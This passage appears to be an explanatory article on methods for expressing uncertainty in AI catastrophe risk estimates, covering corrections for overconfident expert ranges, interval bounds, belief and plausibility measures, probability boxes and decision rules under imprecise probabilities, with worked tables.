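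Another option is to compare the distribution with later beliefs. If the spread describes how far a modeller's probability might move in five years, they can write down a 90% interval now and check whether it contains their probability five years later. Over many questions, about 90% of the intervals should. This tests what the spread is meant to describe, but the modeller chooses both the interval and the later probability, so somebody who never changes their mind will always pass. In the 2023 discussion between sceptics and people concerned about AI risk, both groups moved very little in eight weeks. Narrow distributions would have looked well calibrated for both, although the groups' medians differed by a factor of more than 100.

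Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which makes the scoring harder to game. The 2022 tournament used it for questions that would take too long to resolve. In some settings, including forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it has worked about as well as ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works for AI catastrophe. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which may not hold when there is little evidence, and future participants could repeat the first tournament's published medians. Even if the method works, it rewards forecasters for predicting opinion accurately, and a whole panel can share the same mistake.

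### How to widen a range

For measurable quantities, an analyst can use a record of hits and misses to correct an expert's future ranges. If the expert's distributions are normal on the logit scale, correctly centred and too narrow by a constant factor, the correction is:

new σ = old σ × z(stated) / z(actual)

Here z(c) is the number of standard deviations on each side of the mean needed to contain a share c of a normal distribution, which is 1.645 for 90% and 0.674 for 50%. Psychologists often find that people's 90% intervals contain the true value only about half the time. For someone with that record, σ should be 1.645/0.674 = 2.44 times as large.

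The table applies this to a logit-normal distribution with a median of 10% and σ = 1, keeping the median fixed.

| Record used for the correction | Multiply σ by | New 90% interval | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 2% to 37% | 13% |
| 80% intervals that contain the truth 68% of the time, as in Speirs-Bridge and colleagues | 1.29 | 1.3% to 48% | 15% |
| 90% intervals that contain it 60% of the time, the higher count for the ice-sheet experts | 1.95 | 0.4% to 73% | 20% |
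| 90% intervals that contain it 50% of the time | 2.44 | 0.2% to 86% | 23% |

The size of the correction is uncertain. The confidence interval that Speirs-Bridge and colleagues report for their experts' overconfidence corresponds to multipliers from about 1.08 to 1.53.

Widening a distribution around a fixed median usually moves the mean, and here the move is large. The largest correction also adds a slight second peak near 97%, so an expert's estimate of "about 10%" becomes a distribution in which a probability near 97% is more likely than one near 80%. An analyst can avoid both effects by keeping the mean at 13.4% and letting the median fall.

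| | Before widening | Median kept, σ = 2.44 | Mean kept, σ = 2.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval | 2% to 37% | 0.2% to 86% | 0.06% to 66% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 3.4% |
| Mean | 13.4% | 23.2% | 13.4% |
| Chance that p is below 1% | 0.8% | 16% | 30% |
| Mean product of six such steps, drawn independently | 6 in a million | 156 in a million | 6 in a million |
| At least one event in 50 exposures that share the same p | 94% | 80% | 66% |

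If the steps are independent, widening the distribution leaves the overall risk unchanged when the mean is fixed, but multiplies it by about 27 when the median is fixed. For a recurring danger, widening lowers the risk in both cases because it makes a very small p more likely. So widening a distribution isn't automatically the cautious choice, and with the median fixed it can raise the risk estimate in one model and lower it in another.

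Whether widening an expert's range should also raise the mean depends on what the expert meant by the central number. Suppose the expert gave 10% as their median estimate of the success rate of a common type of cyberattack. If the expert's ranges are usually too narrow, the true rate could be much higher than they think, so the mean should rise when the range is widened. If 10% was instead the expert's probability that a one-off step will happen, it was already a mean, and overconfidence about ranges is no reason to raise it.

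### Whether the correction carries over to step probabilities

A correction based on one person's answers is useful only if their overconfidence persists from one question to the next. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. If experts differed only by luck, this would be expected in two or three studies.

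This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others within a study. It is weaker evidence of a lasting skill, because someone who was tired or careless throughout an elicitation would also look consistent. The test questions also came from the experts' own fields and had measurable answers. A correction learned from such questions may well apply to an expert's estimate of how often ransomware attacks succeed, but nobody has tested it on anything like the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity.

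A single multiplier may be wrong even for measurable quantities. In one set of experiments, people's 90% intervals were too narrow, their 70% intervals were about right, and their 50% intervals were too wide. Multiplying σ by 2.44 would fix the tails of such a distribution but make its middle worse. A better correction would lengthen the tails while leaving the centre alone, but this requires a more flexible curve and many more test answers to fit it. The formula also assumes that experts' ranges are centred correctly, which was clearly false for the question on which all 20 ice-sheet medians were too low.

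For step probabilities, the more relevant record is how often events assigned a given probability actually happen, and it leads to a different correction. If forecasters' probabilities are usually too extreme, an analyst should move the probabilities themselves toward 50%. For example, if the forecasters' record supports halving every logit, a step at 80% falls to 67% and a step at 10% rises to 25%.

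| Six independent steps | Risk before the correction | Risk after halving each logit |
|---|---|---|
| Each 80% | 26.2% | 8.8% |
| Each 10% | 1 in a million | 244 in a million |

The same correction cuts the risk by two-thirds in one model and multiplies it by 244 in the other. Applying it to a catastrophe model would require very good evidence, and the record on ordinary events can't provide much. Forecasters' probabilities may be too extreme for events with even odds but not for rare ones, and the experts who built the model may already have allowed for their own overconfidence.

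Changing how experts are questioned may improve their ranges more than correcting the ranges mathematically. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) summarises the psychological research as showing that no mathematical correction for narrow ranges works consistently, while changing how people think about the question might help a lot. The result for the four-part question also suggests this, though its benefit is uncertain. An expert who sees that their range for a success rate excludes several recorded cases can reconsider the centre of the range as well as its width, whereas a multiplier adjusts only the width.

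A modeller who still suspects that a step's distribution is too narrow can run the model with σ multiplied by 1, 1.3 and 2.4, holding the mean fixed. If the model covers a single catastrophe with independent steps, the mean risk won't change, so any difference beyond simulation noise suggests a software error. If the steps are linked or the danger recurs, the results will differ, and the modeller can report all three. The overconfidence of ice-sheet experts is a good reason to try the wider distributions, but it doesn't show which width is right for AI.

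## Using bounds instead of a single distribution

Suppose each of six steps has a conditional probability between 60% and 95%, and the modeller has no reason to favour any value in that range. The lowest risk is 0.60⁶, or 4.7%, and the highest is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%. Drawing the six values independently from uniform distributions over that range gives a 90% interval of about 12% to 35%. This interval is about two-thirds narrower than the range between the bounds, but the narrowing comes from the choice of distribution and not from any evidence about AI. Some analysts conclude that a modeller in this position should report bounds instead.

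### Three arguments against a single distribution

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, argues roughly as follows:

1. Uncertainty comes from randomness and from ignorance.
2. Probability handles randomness well, but a single probability mixes together the evidence for an event, the evidence against it and the evidence nobody has.
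3. Ignorance dominates in the case of AI catastrophe, which has no history of repeated events.
4. Experts should therefore state the strength of the evidence on each side, as well as a probability.

Lohn thinks second-order distributions are only a small improvement because they require choosing a shape, such as uniform or normal, that the evidence rarely justifies.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with what a government can justify:

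1. A government that imposes costly restrictions must be able to explain its reasons to the people who bear the costs.
2. It can defend a probability by pointing to past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record.
3. AI extinction has no comparable past cases, no theory that yields a probability, and no way to measure anyone's skill at predicting it.
4. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities.

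Narayanan and Kapoor would accept a risk estimate for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones, and physics helps to estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe. For AI, they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that policies should then also help if the risk is high. The objection is fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly on the grounds that restrictions would probably increase the risk, and that forecast is also uncertain.

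The third argument concerns what a model leaves out. Grossi, in *What are the odds?*, reasons like this:

1. Risk has known odds, while uncertainty has odds that are unknown or undefined.
2. A layered model covers only the safeguards its author thought of.
3. The true risk also depends on safeguards missing from the list, and nobody can estimate how many there are or how well they work.
4. The model therefore supports only a probability that is conditional on what it leaves out.

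Grossi's example has four layers: (1) a technical barrier to extremely powerful AI, (2) a ban on research into it, (3) alignment, and (4) oversight that can disable dangerous systems. Each has a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones fail.

| Version of the model | Risk |
|---|---|
| Four layers at 50% | 6.25% |
| Half of the oversight methods need aligned AI, so they fail when alignment does | 9.4% |
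| Another group of oversight methods needs a successful ban | 10.4% |
| Four original layers and one unknown layer at 50% | 3.1% |
| The unknown layer turns out to be four layers, each at 50% | 0.39% |

These figures differ by a factor of 27, and all come from treating unknown possibilities as equally likely, a principle Grossi admits is controversial. They are good evidence against entering 50% to mean "no idea", but weaker evidence that no range can be defended, because a modeller may have good reasons to doubt a particular layer.

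Grossi's argument also counts against bounds. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes frontier AI as a case of radical uncertainty, in which nobody can conceive of all the relevant events. Bounds leave out the events nobody has conceived of, just as a single distribution does.

### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's alternative starts with the example of a six-sided die. An analyst has seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank. The analyst can record this as three numbers that sum to 1: certainty that a star will come up (C = 1/6), certainty that it will not (N = 2/6), and ignorance (I = 3/6).

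| Measure | Formula | For the die |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | C | 17% |
| Plausibility | C + I | 67% |
| Probability | C/(C + N) | 33% |

Two experts who both put the chance of catastrophe at 25% might have very different triplets. One might have [0.25, 0.75, 0], which gives a plausibility of 25%, and the other [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives a plausibility of 99.7%. The second expert has almost no evidence either way, and a policymaker would want to know that.

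The weak point is the formula for probability, which assumes that the missing evidence would divide in the same proportion as the existing evidence. If an expert has slight evidence for catastrophe and none against, as in [0.15, 0, 0.85], the formula gives a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally would give 57.5%. An expert can state a triplet without making an assumption about the missing evidence, but anyone who needs a single probability still has to make one.

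Combining experts requires further choices. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe.

| Treatment of the remaining 85% and 80% | Combination rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

In the first row, belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80. In the other rows, the experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.68, and conflict with a weight of 0.29. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and rescales the rest, giving a belief of 0.03/0.71. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

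Both rules treat the experts' evidence as independent. Most AI experts have probably read the same articles, and for such experts Lohn suggests a version of logarithmic pooling instead. Lohn also concedes that the rules can give paradoxical results. Suppose one expert gives 99% to an accident and 1% to misuse, and another gives 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to misuse. Dempster's rule makes misuse certain, because it is the only outcome that neither expert rules out.

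### Interval bounds

An interval is a simpler way to express an uncertain probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance that a model produces inaccurate information at 25% to 50% instead of 40%. To multiply intervals, the modeller multiplies the lower ends together and the upper ends together.

The bounds of 4.7% and 73.5% hold for any distributions on the six ranges, no matter how the steps' probabilities depend on each other. For instance, if a single uniform draw sets where all six probabilities fall in their ranges, the 90% interval is 5.5% to 66%, which is nearly as wide as the bounds.

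The ranges must be for conditional probabilities. If a modeller knows only the separate probabilities of two events, p and q, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives these limits for the chance that both happen:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

Extending this to six events at 80% each gives a range from 0% to 80%, instead of the 26.2% that conditional probabilities would give.

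An interval can be enough to guide a decision. For example, suppose a safeguard would halve the risk of catastrophe. It is worth buying if its cost, as a share of the loss from catastrophe, is less than half the risk. If it costs 2% of the loss, the risk must be above 4%, which is true everywhere between 4.7% and 73.5%. If it costs 10%, the risk must be above 20%, which is true in only part of the interval, so the interval alone doesn't determine whether to buy it.

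### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, bounds a whole family of curves. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, define it as a pair of cumulative curves, one giving the largest share of the distribution that could lie at or below each value and the other giving the smallest. Take the expert from an earlier section whose median for a step was 10% and whose 95th percentile was 36.6%:

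| Value of the step's probability | Smallest share at or below it | Largest share at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to just under 10% | 0% | 50% |
| 10% to just under 36.6% | 50% | 95% |
| 36.6% to just under 100% | 95% | 100% |

The mean is 6.3% if all the weight is as low as the bounds allow, and 26.5% if it is as high as they allow. The means of the fitted beta and logit-normal, 13.2% and 13.4%, were close only because the two curves have similar shapes. Over six independent steps like this one, the risk could be from 0.06 to 344 in a million.

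Asking for the mean also narrows the box, since with a mean of μ, at most (1 − μ)/(1 − x) of the weight can lie at or below a smaller value x. If the mean is 10%, up to 91% of the weight could lie at or below 1%. With that same mean, the chance of at least one event over 50 exposures that share the same unknown probability could be anywhere from 10% to 99.5%.

To multiply two boxes, software cuts each one into slices, which are weighted intervals, and multiplies every slice of one by every slice of the other. The box in the table has three slices: 0% to 10% with 50% of the weight, 10% to 36.6% with 45%, and 36.6% to 100% with 5%. If two independent steps both have this box, their lowest slices combine into an interval from 0% to 1% with 25% of the weight. This is the only combined interval that lies wholly below 2%, but intervals with 95% of the weight start below 2%, so the chance that the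 product is at most 2% is between 25% and 95%. These two figures are the belief and plausibility of that statement, and Ferson and colleagues show how to convert between the two methods.

A regulator could check a box against a threshold. If the rule requires 90% confidence that a step's probability is below 50%, this expert's box passes, because at least 95% of the weight is below 50%. If the limit is 20% instead, the box allows anywhere from 50% to 95% confidence that the probability is below 20%, so the regulator would need more information.

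### Sets of distributions

A modeller can also keep a set of complete distributions, perhaps one for each expert or theory, and report the highest and lowest results. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares rules for making decisions with such a set, using the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

| Bet | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Range of expected gain |
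|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

| Rule | Bets it permits |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin: choose the highest worst-case expected gain | 5 |
| Γ-maximax: choose the highest best-case expected gain | 2 |
| E-admissibility: keep any bet that is best under at least one probability in the set | 1, 2, 3 |
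| Maximality: drop a bet only if some other bet beats it under every probability | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Interval dominance: drop a bet only if its best case is below another bet's worst case | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |

The cautious rule, Γ-maximin, selects bet 5, which isn't the best bet under any single probability. The three rules that don't favour the best or worst case each leave three to five bets, so the bettor needs another reason to pick one.

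### The case for a single probability

Someone who buys the 10% safeguard acts as if the risk is above 20%, and someone who declines it acts as if the risk is lower. The European Food Safety Authority accepts bounds but prefers probability because, as Benford and colleagues explain, decision-makers need to know how likely the alternatives are relative to each other. Touzet and colleagues also consider Bayesian probabilities the natural framework for AI risk, since analysts can update them as they test new models.

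Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, argues that there is no acceptable rule for making choices with interval probabilities. Suppose your probability for rain is the interval from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone offers you A, then immediately B. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5. But A's expected gain ranges from −$5 to $12.50 and B's from −$7.50 to $10, so many rules let you refuse both and give up the certain $5. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted this consequence, and *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* proposes a theory meant to answer Elga.

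Betting according to the midpoint, 45%, would avoid the problem, but Elga objects that this restores the precision the interval was supposed to avoid. The midpoint also isn't well defined in a model with several steps. The midpoint of the overall bounds, 4.7% and 73.5%, is 39%, but multiplying the midpoints of the six steps gives 21.7%.

Very wide bounds can also prevent learning. If the interval for a hypothesis runs from 0 to 1, it stays that wide after any evidence short of proof, because such evidence cannot move a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Starting from 1% to 99% allows learning, but the result depends on the lower bound. After three independent warning signs, each seven times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, a lower bound of 1% rises to 78%, while one of 0.1% rises to only 26%. Few people could defend choosing one of these lower bounds over the other, so setting bounds also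 requires judgement.

### Running the model under several distributions

A modeller can take a middle course by running the model with several defensible distributions and checking whether the decision changes. Here are six for the example with steps between 60% and 95%:

| Distribution for each step | Mean risk |
|---|---|
| Triangular, most likely value 60%, independent | 13.5% |
| Uniform, independent | 21.7% |
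| Uniform, one shared draw | 27.4% |
| Logit-normal with a 90% interval of 60% to 95%, independent | 29.9% |
| Triangular, most likely value 95%, independent | 33.5% |
| The same logit-normal, one shared draw | 36.9% |

The next table applies these results to a safeguard that halves the risk.

| Cost, as a share of the loss | Worth buying if the risk is above | Decision from the bounds alone | Decision from the six distributions |
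|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Buy | Buy under all six |
| 5% | 10% | Undecided | Buy under all six |
| 10% | 20% | Undecided | Buy under five |
| 25% | 50% | Undecided | Decline under all six |
| 40% | 80% | Decline | Decline under all six |

The test determines the decision in two of the three cases where the bounds do not. In the remaining case, buying is the wrong choice only under the distribution that favours low values, so the modeller knows to investigate whether low values are more likely.

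Agreement among distributions is only as reliable as the list of distributions tested. If every step had a probability close to 62%, the risk would be 5.7%, and the safeguard costing 5% would no longer be worth buying. Disagreement between people can matter more than the choice of curve. In the 2023 discussion between sceptics and people concerned about AI, the final medians were 0.12% and 20%, so a typical concerned participant would buy the 2% safeguard and a typical sceptic would not. Trying more curves on one side's estimates would not reveal this disagreement. Jackson and colleagues add that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, so the list should include models with different steps.

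The safeguard's effect also needs testing. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies make AI more controllable as part of ordinary product development, which makes it hard to define what the risk would be without any safety work. Treating extinction as an almost unlimited loss can also make the distributions agree, because nearly any safeguard then passes under all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this result to Pascal's wager.

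EFSA's *Reporting uncertainty analysis* advises assessors to state the overall result for the uncertainties they have quantified and describe the rest separately. For the safeguard costing 5% of the loss, a modeller could write: "The safeguard is worth buying under all six distributions, but not if the risk is below 10%, which our bounds allow. We assume that it halves the risk and that our six steps cover every route to catastrophe. We have not estimated how likely those assumptions are to be wrong."
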